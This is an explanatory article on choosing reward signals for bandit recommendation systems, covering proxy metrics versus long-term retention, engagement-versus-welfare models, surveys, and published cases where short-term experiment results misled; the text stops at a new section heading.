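# Designing reward signals for bandit systems: long-term outcomes, short-term metrics and competing stakeholders

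## What a bandit is, and why someone has to choose its reward

A bandit is a learning algorithm that repeatedly picks one option from a set, observes the result, and uses it to make better choices. Researchers call the options arms, after the levers of slot machines. Like a gambler facing a row of machines, the algorithm learns only about the one it picks. The reward is the number the algorithm is designed to maximize. The mathematical study of the problem dates back to 1933, and companies such as Amazon, Google, Netflix and Yahoo! have since used bandits to pick recommendations. Other companies use them to set prices or decide how much stock to buy.

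Most bandit theory concerns how fast an algorithm can learn once the reward is fixed. In a working product, engineers have to choose that reward themselves. They care about outcomes such as whether a subscriber will still be there in six months, but no algorithm can observe that when it picks a song, so they have to measure something else instead. If they choose the wrong measure, a better algorithm will only settle on the wrong arm sooner.

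### The loop

Suppose an audio app has a single recommendation slot at the top of its home screen, which can show a viral clip, a podcast series, a local album or a playlist of new artists. Liu and Li (2021), in *A Map of Bandits for E-commerce*, describe the round that a bandit repeats in such a setting. When a user opens the app, the algorithm observes a context, x_t, which here might include the time of day and the user's listening history. It picks an arm, a_t, which here is one of the four options. It then receives a reward, r_t, which depends on both the context and the arm, and updates its estimate of how well that arm does in that kind of context.

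An algorithm that uses the context x_t is a contextual bandit. A basic bandit has no x_t and looks for one arm that is best for everybody, which is often a poor fit. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of medicine, where a basic bandit assumes that one treatment suits all patients.

This is a bandit problem because there is no feedback on the options the app didn't show. If the app shows the album and the user scrolls past, nobody finds out what the user would have done with the podcast. Liu and Li contrast this with ordinary classification, where knowing the correct label is enough to score every possible answer. A bandit therefore has to explore, meaning that it must sometimes pick an arm that does not currently look best. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that an algorithm that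 always picks arm 1 cannot find out whether arm 2 is better. One common method adds a bonus to the estimate of any arm whose value is still uncertain, and the bonus shrinks as data comes in. Another, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's expected reward, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw.

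The rule that maps a context to an arm, or to a probability for each arm, is the policy. Theorists grade a learning algorithm by its regret, the reward it lost by comparison with always choosing the best arm or, when there are contexts, with the best policy π* in some class:

Regret(T) = Σ_t E[ r(x_t, π*(x_t)) − r(x_t, a_t) ], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

If the best policy would have earned 100 clicks over some period and the bandit earned 90, its regret is 10 clicks. Regret is measured in the units of the reward, so when the reward is clicks, a proof that an algorithm has low regret shows that it collects clicks efficiently but doesn't show whether anyone should want them.

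One more quantity matters for everything that follows, the probability with which the system chose the arm it did. A health trial offers a simple case. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe an app that tries to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When a participant in the notification group walked into a grocery store or restaurant during the first two months, the app sent a notification with probability 80 percent and stayed silent with probability 20 percent. Because the team knew those numbers, it could correct for them afterwards. If p_t is the logged probability of the choice in round t, the standard correction estimates the value of a different policy π as

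V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ_t r_t · π(a_t | x_t) / p_t.

This is the simplest form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. Suppose the invented app has been choosing each of its four arms with probability 1/4, and someone proposes to show the podcast every time. The formula drops all the rounds that showed something else and counts each podcast round four times. The estimate is unbiased, but it is noisier because three quarters of the log goes unused. The formula can't evaluate an arm that the old policy never chose, because the log contains no rounds with that arm to reweight.

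Because the probabilities describe only the choice, a team that also keeps the raw outcomes can rescore an old log under a new reward. This is a good reason to store both from the first day.

### What a bandit leaves out

Full reinforcement learning is the more general problem in which a choice can change later contexts. Liu and Li give the example of a shopping site, where what a shopper sees on a product page depends on what the search page showed earlier, and the final revenue depends on every page in between. An algorithm that maximises that revenue has to account for the whole session. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a contextual bandit instead takes the sequence of contexts as given and maximises reward conditional on them.

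This omission matters for the audio app. A user who has had a viral clip every morning for a month may be bored when they open the app on day 31, or may not open it at all. A bandit that scores each showing by the immediate response doesn't account for this. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024) make the same distinction in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, a paper on podcast recommendations at Spotify. They write that contextual bandits learn to optimise the immediate reward from a recommendation, while reinforcement learning optimises a sequence of interactions with one user.

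People still use bandits mostly because reinforcement learning, the more general method, needs more complicated algorithms, and the long-term effects it tries to capture are often too small to estimate. Liu and Li acknowledge that a bandit may be the wrong formulation when those effects are large, but still recommend it as a baseline or a place to start. Reinforcement learning also requires someone to choose a reward. In *PrefRec*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), researchers at Nanyang Technological University and the video company Kuaishou, apply it to recommendation because they want long-term engagement, and find that success depends on a reward function that is hard to design. The reward should track the ultimate goal as closely as possible and arrive often enough to guide each step. Clicks arrive often enough but don't track the goal closely, while changes in how often someone visits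 the app are closer to the goal but arrive too rarely.

A designer who stays with a bandit has only one place to put the future, and that is the reward itself.

### The reward in the textbook and in the product

Slivkins opens with three stylised problems, each with its reward specified. A news site picks a headline and gets 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A shop picks a price and gets that price if the customer buys. An investor picks a stock each morning and gets its change in value over the day. For the shop and the investor, the reward is the money they want, and they learn it within the day. Clicks are the right reward for the news site only because the example stipulates that the site's goal is to maximise total clicks, and few editors would describe their goal that way.

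The textbook is about learning, so the theory starts after the reward has been chosen, which is the step where a real project is most likely to go wrong. Gonzalez and colleagues describe how they chose the reward for their salt trial. They wanted participants to make low-salt choices in the shop or the restaurant, which no phone sensor can detect. Asking participants on the spot would have been a burden, many would not have answered, and the answers might not have matched what people ate. Laboratory measures of sodium are not available within minutes of a notification. The team settled on whether the participant opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving, a window long enough to catch a search for low-salt dishes and short enough to leave out most unrelated use.

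That is a proxy, a quickly observed measure that stands in for the outcome people care about. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that designers of such trials commonly confuse the two. In their own trial, a participant who has learned to pick low-salt food without help has less reason to open the app. The reward then falls even though the treatment has worked, and the algorithm may respond by sending fewer reminders than the team would like. They foresaw this and accepted it, partly because people tire of notifications anyway. They could weigh this trade-off only because they had specified the proxy and the behaviour separately.

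### Why retention cannot serve as the reward

Retention, whether a subscriber stays, looks like a much better candidate than opening an app. Netflix has published more about it than most companies. Its revenue came from a monthly fee that members could cancel at any time, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) reasoned that maximising revenue was roughly the same as maximising the value members got from the service. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, treated recommendation as a contextual bandit problem and still called retention their north star, the outcome the designers care about. But they judged it impractical to optimise for retention alone, and trained on proxy rewards that they revise through repeated tests.

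Part of the trouble is that retention takes a long time to measure. Netflix's experiments in 2015 typically ran for two to six months. New members had a free first month in which few cancelled, so Netflix couldn't measure their retention accurately until a month after the last of them had joined. That delay is acceptable to a person reading the result of one experiment, but a bandit is supposed to update as it goes. If it waits weeks for each reward, it acts on old estimates in the meantime, and Pan and colleagues note that an out-of-date policy is particularly bad at recommending newer titles. The problem is common outside entertainment. At Thumbtack, an online marketplace, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, work on push notifications meant to lead to a later conversion, such as a booking or a purchase. The conversion shows up weeks after the message,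 far too late to train on, so choosing a faster reward is one of the team's first decisions. Zhang (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, explains that recommender systems must either wait for the full reward and learn slowly or use short-term signals that reflect the goal imperfectly. Predicting the late outcome from early signals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Even if retention could be measured quickly, it would be a very sparse signal. It gives a single yes or no for a member who may have seen hundreds of recommendations, and most members would have stayed or left whatever the app showed them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt expect better recommendations to retain members who were "on the fence", and report that even a difference of 0.1 percentage points in retention took a very meaningful improvement to the product. They calculate that if about half the members in a test stay, distinguishing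 50.05 percent from 49.95 percent requires roughly 2 million members in each group.

The figure follows from the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n) for n members in each group and a retention rate p. For p = 0.5 and n = 2 million that is 0.05 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 points is only two standard errors from zero. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, an effect one tenth as large would need a hundred times as many people, or 200 million per group. The effects in these tests came from changing an algorithm for months, whereas a bandit has to detect the effect of what it put in one slot on one occasion.

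Maystre and colleagues compare that task to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health. Even with unlimited data, it would be hard to decide which recommendation deserves credit. Suppose a user finds a podcast through a search, sees it again on the home page a week later, and is a regular listener two months on. The credit may belong to the first recommendation, the reminder, or an earlier playlist. It can also depend on later recommendations, because suggesting a new show may only be worth much if they bring it back. Xue and colleagues find the same problem with short videos. When a user starts visiting more often, nobody can tell which video caused the change, and a reward given only at the start or end of a visit is too sparse to learn a sensible policy from.

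A bandit trained on retention would therefore learn mostly from chance variation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt sometimes saw a statistically significant rise in retention during a test, with no rise in viewing to explain it. They routinely reran those tests, and the gain usually did not recur. An algorithm that updates on every outcome would learn from such a gain without checking whether it recurs.

More recent work at Netflix faces the same problem. Its experimentation teams all ultimately care about the same north star metrics, but most find it "highly impractical" to measure them in short tests, so each has developed its own proxies (Netflix, 2024). In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) present a new Netflix ranking system built on a large language model. It is not a bandit, but its training also needs rewards, and these too are proxies learned from historical data, because the true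 long-term metrics are noisy and delayed. In a four-week test on about a tenth of Netflix's traffic, the new system improved the company's core online metric by 0.006 percent. They consider that a meaningful gain at Netflix's scale, and it probably is. But it took replacing an entire ranker to achieve it, which suggests that a single recommendation has very little effect on any long-term metric.

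Long-term outcomes can still be a workable target. Maystre and colleagues optimised for listening over months, with large gains, by modelling the habits that users form with particular shows rather than training the algorithm on an overall verdict on the app.

### Whose outcome?

Even if a company could measure immediately and without error how each recommendation affected retention, it would still have to choose what to reward, because retention is not the only thing at stake. The slot in the invented app affects listeners, who want something good to play; musicians and podcast makers, some of whom depend on being shown; and the company itself. Each is a stakeholder, a party whose interests the system's choices affect, and what is best for one may not be best for the others.

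Real systems already have such conflicts in their rewards. Li and colleagues' ranker uses proxies for long-term satisfaction, plus a second group of rewards that shift exposure between films, games, live events and podcasts, or between new and established titles, to meet business aims. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) lists clicks, shares, viewing time and broader objectives such as diversity and fairness among the things recommender systems often have to balance. In Liu and Li's map of bandit problems, the reward can be a list of numbers, one for each objective. Someone must then decide how to trade the numbers against each other, or which to maximise and which to keep within limits. Better measurement cannot settle that, because the parties would disagree about the trade even if they agreed on all the figures.

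### One slot, four arms

The audio app and the numbers in the table are invented. The first column gives the share of showings that lead to a click, and the second gives the share that lead to a finished item. The third gives the number of extra days a user is active over the following 60 days, compared with leaving the slot empty.

| Arm (invented example) | Click rate | Finish rate | Extra active days per user over 60 days | Income to small suppliers (dollars) |
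|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, viral clip | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| B, podcast series | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C, local album | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| D, new-artist playlist | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 0.065 |

These are averages over all users, and for simplicity we assume the same arm is best for everyone. A real team would start without these numbers. It could estimate the click averages within hours, but the active-days averages would take two months and a great many users.

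If the bandit's reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, as in the textbook news site example, it will settle on A, which has a click rate of 0.30. Pan and colleagues warn of this outcome when they say that pushing click rates too hard can promote clickbait. If the reward is extra active days, the bandit settles on B, which yields 0.10 days. If the reward is income to small suppliers, it settles on C, which yields $0.10. In each case the algorithm works correctly, and its regret per round, measured in the chosen reward, falls towards zero.

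## Deciding what outcome the reward should stand for

The best arm in the invented audio app depends on the measure, so before writing a reward function, the team has to decide which outcome it cares about, for whom, and over what period.

People often say that a platform "maximises" something without saying at what level. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop of 18 specialists from technology platforms and research institutions, distinguishes four levels, from highest to lowest. The first is the goals of a whole company or team, such as the number of people who use the product each day. The second is the effect of a team's work over six to twelve months, which the company measures against users who did not get the new features. The third is the metrics that a team checks before launching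 a change, usually after a test of one or two weeks. The fourth is the predictions that go into the ranking formula, such as the probability of a click. The north star belongs at the first level and a bandit's reward at the fourth. The reward need not resemble the north star, as long as raising the reward also raises the north star.

YouTube changed its top-level metric more than once. In 2012 it switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues note that clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. By 2019 the company had moved on to "quality watch time", but Fortune (2019) reported that it had not yet decided how the metric would work, even though YouTube used its corporate metrics to set staff pay and build its recommender. Nobody can check a reward against a north star metric until that metric is defined precisely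 enough to compute.

Designers also need to decide whose outcomes the reward should stand for. A later section covers the interests of suppliers and the platform, but even among users, an average can hide large differences. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an average change of 1 percent across all users may be a change of 10 percent for a tenth of them. Diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. YouTube once changed its recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users who saw the most of it, a group that an average would have obscured.

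### When behaviour misstates what people want

Most recommender systems rely on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

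Their model splits a user into two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The other looks ahead, decides whether to open the app at all, and has the preferences that Kleinberg and colleagues treat as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self.
- W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere.
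- q is the probability, after each item, that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. In the first, the user wants to be there and gains v̄ − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the forward-looking self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of those costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

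Expected utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

as long as the utility is not negative. If it is, the user stays away and both are zero.

For example, suppose W = 1, v̄ = 2, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The average session is then five items long and worth 5 to the user. The platform can double its length by finding content that holds the user's considered interest for longer. This raises q to 0.9 and makes the session worth 10. The platform can also double the length by keeping q at 0.8 and finding more moreish content, which raises p to 5/6, but the session is then worth nothing to the user. The platform logs the same session length in both cases. If p rises any further, the user expects to lose by visiting and quits, so session length drops from ten items to zero, with no earlier decline for the platform to notice.

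Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that when moreishness is the only thing that varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. When moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and utility rise together up to a point, after which engagement keeps rising while utility falls. The platform in the model wants to make users happy but fails because it can see only what they do.

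This theoretical result depends on counting the forward-looking self as the real one. Many people who want their software to serve users better make the same choice. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025), which convened a group of experts on recommender systems, defines long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The choice is reasonable, but someone who watches silly clips after a hard day may endorse that on reflection too. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that not every appeal to impulse makes users worse off, and that a host would be wrong to remove all the chips.

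### Asking people instead

If behaviour is unreliable, a platform can ask users directly. A survey can reach a random sample of users, whereas a small minority often produces most of the clicks and comments. Surveys can also measure things that clicks can't. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used surveys about individual items to help rank content.

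But surveys have biases of their own. Several participants had found that asking users whether a post angers them gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. It was hard to get people to choose anything below 4 on five-point scales. "Worth your time" was such a low bar that the answers barely separated the acceptable from the very good. YouTube at one point offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" on which every option in between was "good" or better. The choice of question can also reflect the answers a company wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

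Most users never answer a survey, so platforms train models to predict their answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Asking about the whole product avoids the need to judge single items, but the answers hardly change. When Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, one of its largest changes, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 percent.

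Neither behaviour nor survey answers can simply overrule the other. Behavioural data is plentiful but doesn't distinguish wanting something from being hooked on it, and survey answers are scarce and depend on how the questions are worded. A team can still learn from disagreements between the two. For example, if listeners finish a series and then say it wasn't worth their time, the team has a reason to look more closely before rewarding finished episodes.

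### What retention measures

Rewarding retention is a partial solution in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, because the impulsive self can prolong a session but the forward-looking self decides whether to start one. A return visit therefore carries information about considered preferences that session length doesn't. This is probably the best argument for a north star metric such as active days or renewed subscriptions.

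However, a return visit shows only that the user expects to be no worse off there than elsewhere. In the example above, the user with the very moreish feed gets nothing from it and still comes back. Two apps could therefore have the same retention even if one is worth much more to its users.

The argument also assumes that people correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them, and that past use doesn't change how they feel about staying away. Kleinberg and colleagues leave the second effect out of their model, but note that formal models of addiction include it. If habit has made staying away unpleasant, someone may return every day without being better off. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments in which people stopped using social media at a researcher's request. A platform would have counted these people as a loss, but they appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier.

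It would be better to measure welfare directly, but ranking changes usually affect it too little for a test to detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these changes typically shift broad measures such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They warn that this does not prove that platforms have no such effects, because experiments on individual users miss part of ranking's impact, including its influence on what publishers produce. Narrower harms are easier to measure. One platform reported that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising general well-being was quite difficult.

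Most teams are therefore left with retention as their main goal, alongside surveys and specific measures of harm. This is defensible as long as nobody treats a rise in retention as proof that users are better off.

### How often the short run misleads

The remaining choice is the time horizon. Companies care about results over quarters or years, but most of their experiments last a few weeks at most. If the early effect of a change were usually the opposite of its long-term effect, most of those experiments would lead to the wrong decision.

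*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants largely agreed that effects rarely reverse sign, with a change helping in the short run and hurting later or the other way round. They thought the published literature overstates how common reversals are because they make better stories. Microsoft researchers had earlier looked for an experiment with a statistically significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other, and could not find one.

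The experts named three exceptions:

- changes to signals of content quality or relevance
- "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away
- pricing experiments with a distortion called lead-day bias, which has to do with how far ahead customers book

Netflix has published the largest systematic comparison of short-term predictions with long-term results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) took 1,098 variants from 200 tests of personalisation algorithms and measured the effect of each over 63 days. It then used a simple linear model to predict each member's 63-day average from only the first 14 days of the same metric. Such a prediction of a long-term outcome from early data is a basic surrogate index. The prediction and the 63-day measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about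 95 percent of the time.

That number is less impressive than it sounds because about 79 percent of the two-month results were not significant, so a team that always answered "no effect" would have matched them about 79 percent of the time. Launch decisions are a better test. For every 100 variants that showed a significant gain at two months, the prediction would have picked out 65, along with about 17 that showed no such gain. None of the variants it picked were significantly harmful at two months. Its errors were mostly missed improvements, which Zhang and colleagues argue are acceptable. A team could make up for them by running about 53 percent more tests, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many. This assumes that the team has enough further ideas and that they are as good as the first ones.

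The study is limited as evidence about the long run. Its 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, so 22 percent of the period being predicted has already been observed. Two months is also short compared with the time some of the reversals described below took to appear. The workshop's view draws on wider experience, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Teams tend to stop experiments early when the effect is very large and to keep only the most important ones running, so the tests that last long enough to show a reversal are an unrepresentative sample.

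### Four reversals

The best documented reversal took place at the search engine Bing. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment in early 2011 that deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million users worse results by using an older ranking algorithm. Sessions per user in that group rose for the first three days and then declined, and the cumulative difference became significant only after almost two weeks. By the end, users with the worse results had been active on 0.3 percent fewer days than the other group.

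The early rise occurred because people who don't find what they want search again. Bad results therefore increase searching until users lose confidence and come back less often. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds. This success rate fell as soon as the results got worse, so the horizon a team needs depends partly on which metric it uses.

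At YouTube the reversal took longer. The company began to demote videos that it considered tabloid-like or "trashy". Three weeks later, people were spending 0.5 percent less time watching, but by three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout, a randomly chosen group that did not get the change. YouTube would have dropped the change if it had judged it by watch time after a two- or three-week test.

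Facebook ran a similar experiment in the opposite direction, removing quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The terms that mattered most had penalised clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, this group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more posts viewed, but after two years it was less active. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the later decline, and they take both this result and YouTube's from books and leaked documents, so little beyond the direction can be checked.

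The last case concerns how many notifications Facebook sends. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which users received only the few notifications most relevant to them. Usage fell at first. The company's data scientists suspected that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, and kept the experiment going for a year. Usage slowly recovered and ended above that of the comparison group, though the account gives no figures.

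In all four cases the early metric counted activity, and the change affected how good or how annoying the product was. People take time to learn that a service has got better or worse, and longer to change their habits. Most product tests don't touch content quality, which may be why reversals are rare among them. But replacing clicks with finished episodes, or adding a penalty for clickbait, changes which content the system treats as good, so people who design rewards often test the kind of change that can lead to a reversal.

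A bandit's reward also has to rank the arms correctly, which is harder than getting the sign of each arm's effect right. In the table for the invented app, every arm adds some active days compared with an empty slot, so no arm is harmful. But the viral clip gets more clicks than the podcast and adds fewer active days, so a reward based on clicks would have the right sign for both arms and still rank them in the wrong order.

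### An effect that kept growing

Even without a reversal, a short test can get the size of an effect badly wrong. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a 21-month experiment on almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora, from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned listeners to a control group or to one of nine levels of advertising, which combined three, four or six interruptions per hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. Because advertisers didn't fill every ad slot and the experiment covered only the mobile app, the nine groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads per hour.

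More ads reduced listening throughout the experiment, so a one-month test would have shown the right direction but underestimated the size of the effect. At the start, a 1 percent increase in ads cut listening hours by about 0.02 percent. By the end, it cut them by 0.07 percent. The effect on weekly listening grew for a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. In the final month, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2 percent. About 40 percent of that loss came from people who no longer listened at all.

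The difference matters when a company has to weigh lost listening against ad revenue. One extra ad per hour was an increase of roughly 28 percent, so on the early estimate it would have reduced listening by about 0.6 percent. A company willing to lose up to 1 percent of listening in return for the revenue would add the ad if it relied on the early estimate, but not if it relied on the later one.

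More ads also led more listeners to pay for an ad-free subscription, an effect that a reward based only on listening hours would miss. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that, in a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, subscriptions stabilised in less than six months, while listening took more than a year. The same change can therefore need a different measurement horizon for each outcome.

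Effects can also shrink over time. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily use rose by 7 percent at first, but the gain later settled at 2.5 percent. Sigerson and colleagues report that retention metrics are especially prone to such shifts, and that a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, as Google found for changes in advertising, a one-week test would show about 15 percent of it and a two-week test about 28 percent.

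### When the short-run version is enough

Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that the short-run effect on the north star metric itself is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-run effect. A team that cares about active days over six months can start with active days over the first week or two. This works best for routine changes of a kind the company has tested before, when the team only needs to know which option is better. Participants judged the short-run effect mostly by whether it led to the same decision as the long-run effect, which is an easier test than predicting the size of the long-run effect.

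This approach won't work if the north star has no short-run version. Nobody can measure monthly active users in a two-week test, and travel bookings are so infrequent that a site needs earlier signs of intent. Sigerson and colleagues also advise caution about revenue where it trades off against engagement, and about new products or radical changes to old ones. Changes to content quality and to the number of notifications call for the same caution, as in the cases above. The team needs a longer experiment in all of these situations, and whenever the decision depends on the size of an effect, as it did at Pandora.

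How long a holdout should run is a matter of judgement. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* calls for 12 months or more. A year was enough to reveal the gain from fewer notifications and most of the effect of Pandora's ads. It may not have been enough for Facebook's quality terms, since results were published only for one month and two years, and nobody has said when the effect changed sign. Few companies run many long holdouts, because they are expensive to maintain and can keep a better product from the people in them. Sigerson and colleagues argue that even a few are worth running, because without them a company can't find out whether its short-term metrics predict long-term outcomes.

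A bandit keeps learning, so its policy in month ten differs from its policy in month one, and a holdout measures the effect of the whole sequence of policies. Short tests over-represent heavy users and miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test, including lapsed listeners whom a better recommendation might have brought back.

For the invented app, a sensible north star metric would be active days per listener over 60 days, counting everyone assigned to the test whether or not they came back. A week or two of active days would probably be enough to compare two ways of choosing among similar podcasts. If the team wanted to give the slot to viral clips instead, it should keep a holdout for a year, because the switch would change the quality of the content and the clips are likely to look better in the early numbers.

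## Finding proxy signals and estimating what they are worth

The north star metric for the invented audio app, active days over 60 days, arrives too late to train a bandit. The team needs signals that arrive within minutes or days and respond to a single recommendation. It also has to estimate what each signal is worth in active days, since a finished episode and a click probably don't add the same number.

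### Where candidate signals come from

Clicks are the easiest signal to collect, because each time an item is shown, the user either clicks or doesn't. Pan and colleagues regard the click-through rate as a good baseline for many applications and a reasonable reward for advertisements, where the click is often the whole aim. Completing a show is better evidence than a click that someone enjoyed it, but a member may take several weeks to finish a series. A thumbs-up is more explicit, but many members never give one. Li and colleagues count long plays and strong ratings as high-quality engagement and set different thresholds for different types of content, presumably because an hour is most of a film but a small part of a game.

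Negative signals include skips, dismissals, and items that a user opens and immediately leaves. A team can also give a recommendation some credit for plays or saves that follow later in the session.

A reward can use all of these signals even though none of them exists when the system makes its choice. The policy's inputs must be available at that moment, but the team computes the reward afterwards, from what the user has done since.

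Pan and colleagues refine Netflix's reward in a repeated cycle of four stages, which they call reward engineering:

1. Form a hypothesis about which behaviour reflects lasting satisfaction.
2. Define a new proxy reward that includes it.
3. Train a new bandit policy with that reward on historical data.
4. Run an A/B test, a randomised comparison of the new policy with the current one.

The proxy reward depends on what one member did with one recommended item, for example r = f(play, complete, thumb). If the team at the invented app suspected that finishing an item matters more than clicking on it, it might set the reward to 1 for a finish and 0 otherwise, retrain the bandit on its log, and compare active days in a test. With the earlier table's figures, the new reward would give the slot to the podcast series, which has the highest finish rate, instead of the viral clip.

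Each round of this cycle requires an A/B test, so it helps to start with good hypotheses. Joshi, Kohli and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Hypothesis to Member Satisfaction* how Netflix prioritises ideas using correlations in its logs, causal inference from observational data, and meta-analysis of past A/B tests. They warn that presentation and selection biases distort the logs. For example, a title at the top of the screen gets more plays partly because of its position, and the people who watch a title are mostly those who already expected to like it.

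### Rewarding predicted survey answers

Few users answer surveys, so a reward based on surveys has to rely mostly on predicted answers. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google built such a reward for a large commercial platform. The platform asked users to rate an item from their recent history on a scale from 1 to 5. About 2 percent responded, so only one in thousands of interactions had an answer.

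The answers added information to the behavioural data. Across more than two million rated interactions, users who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but users who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

To fill in the missing answers, Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether each user would have given a rating of 4 or 5. This network shares its representation of users and items with the network that picks recommendations, which has far more data to learn from. Most of the real answers were favourable, so the predictor could have scored well by predicting that every user was satisfied. To prevent this, they gave unfavourable answers several times as much weight in training, then corrected the resulting probabilities.

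The reward multiplies engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction. Multiplication alone reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. Adding a cutoff that sets the reward to zero when the probability is below 0.75 worked better. Suppose two users each spend ten minutes on an item, with predicted probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplication alone gives rewards of 7 and 8, while the cutoff gives 0 and 8.

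In a live test of over a month, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 percent, compared with a reward based on engagement alone. Both figures depend on another model's predictions of satisfaction, so the users' own responses are better evidence. Five-star answers rose by 0.48 percent and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89 percent. Dismissals fell by 3.03 percent, although the reward didn't include them. Christakopoulou and colleagues do not report an effect on retention, so it is unclear whether users also stayed longer. Their recommender used reinforcement learning, but a bandit could use the same reward for each recommendation.

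### Behaviour that comes before more frequent visits

Another approach is to find users whose habits changed and look at what they did beforehand. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), Wang, Sharma and colleagues, all at Google, followed two million infrequent visitors to a large platform for 20 weeks. Only about 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors by the end.

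Many behaviours changed as people became frequent visitors. For example, the share of topics that they came back to repeatedly rose from 15.3 to 46.9 percent. This rise may be a consequence of the new habit, because someone who visits more often has more chances to come back to a topic. A useful proxy has to appear before the outcome it predicts, so Wang and colleagues at Google used only behaviour from the first four weeks to predict who would be a frequent visitor five months after the start. Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They also ran it separately on groups of users who had consumed similar numbers of items, so that it couldn't rely on the amount of activity.

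Within those groups, the model's predictions were only modestly better than chance. Its AUC was between 0.57 and 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen user who became a frequent visitor above one who did not. Two signals were still consistently among the most useful: how widely a user's consumption was spread over topics, and how soon the user returned to the home page.

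Wang and colleagues turned each signal into a multiplier on the existing reward. For topic spread, they computed the entropy D of the topics a user had consumed in the past two weeks, which is higher when consumption covers more topics more evenly. The multiplier was

exp[5 × (D with the new item − D without it)].

If an item raises D by 0.05, its usual reward is multiplied by 1.28, and if it lowers D by 0.05, by 0.78. The other multiplier is 11 if the user returns to the home page within a set time and engages properly with something there, and 1 otherwise.

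Both rewards increased visiting frequency in live tests, and the effect of the topic reward grew as the test went on. These tests are much stronger evidence than the random forest, because a behaviour can predict frequent visits without causing them. The home-page reward's success is less surprising than the topic reward's, because a quick return visit is already a short-run version of visiting often.

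### Signals that change sign

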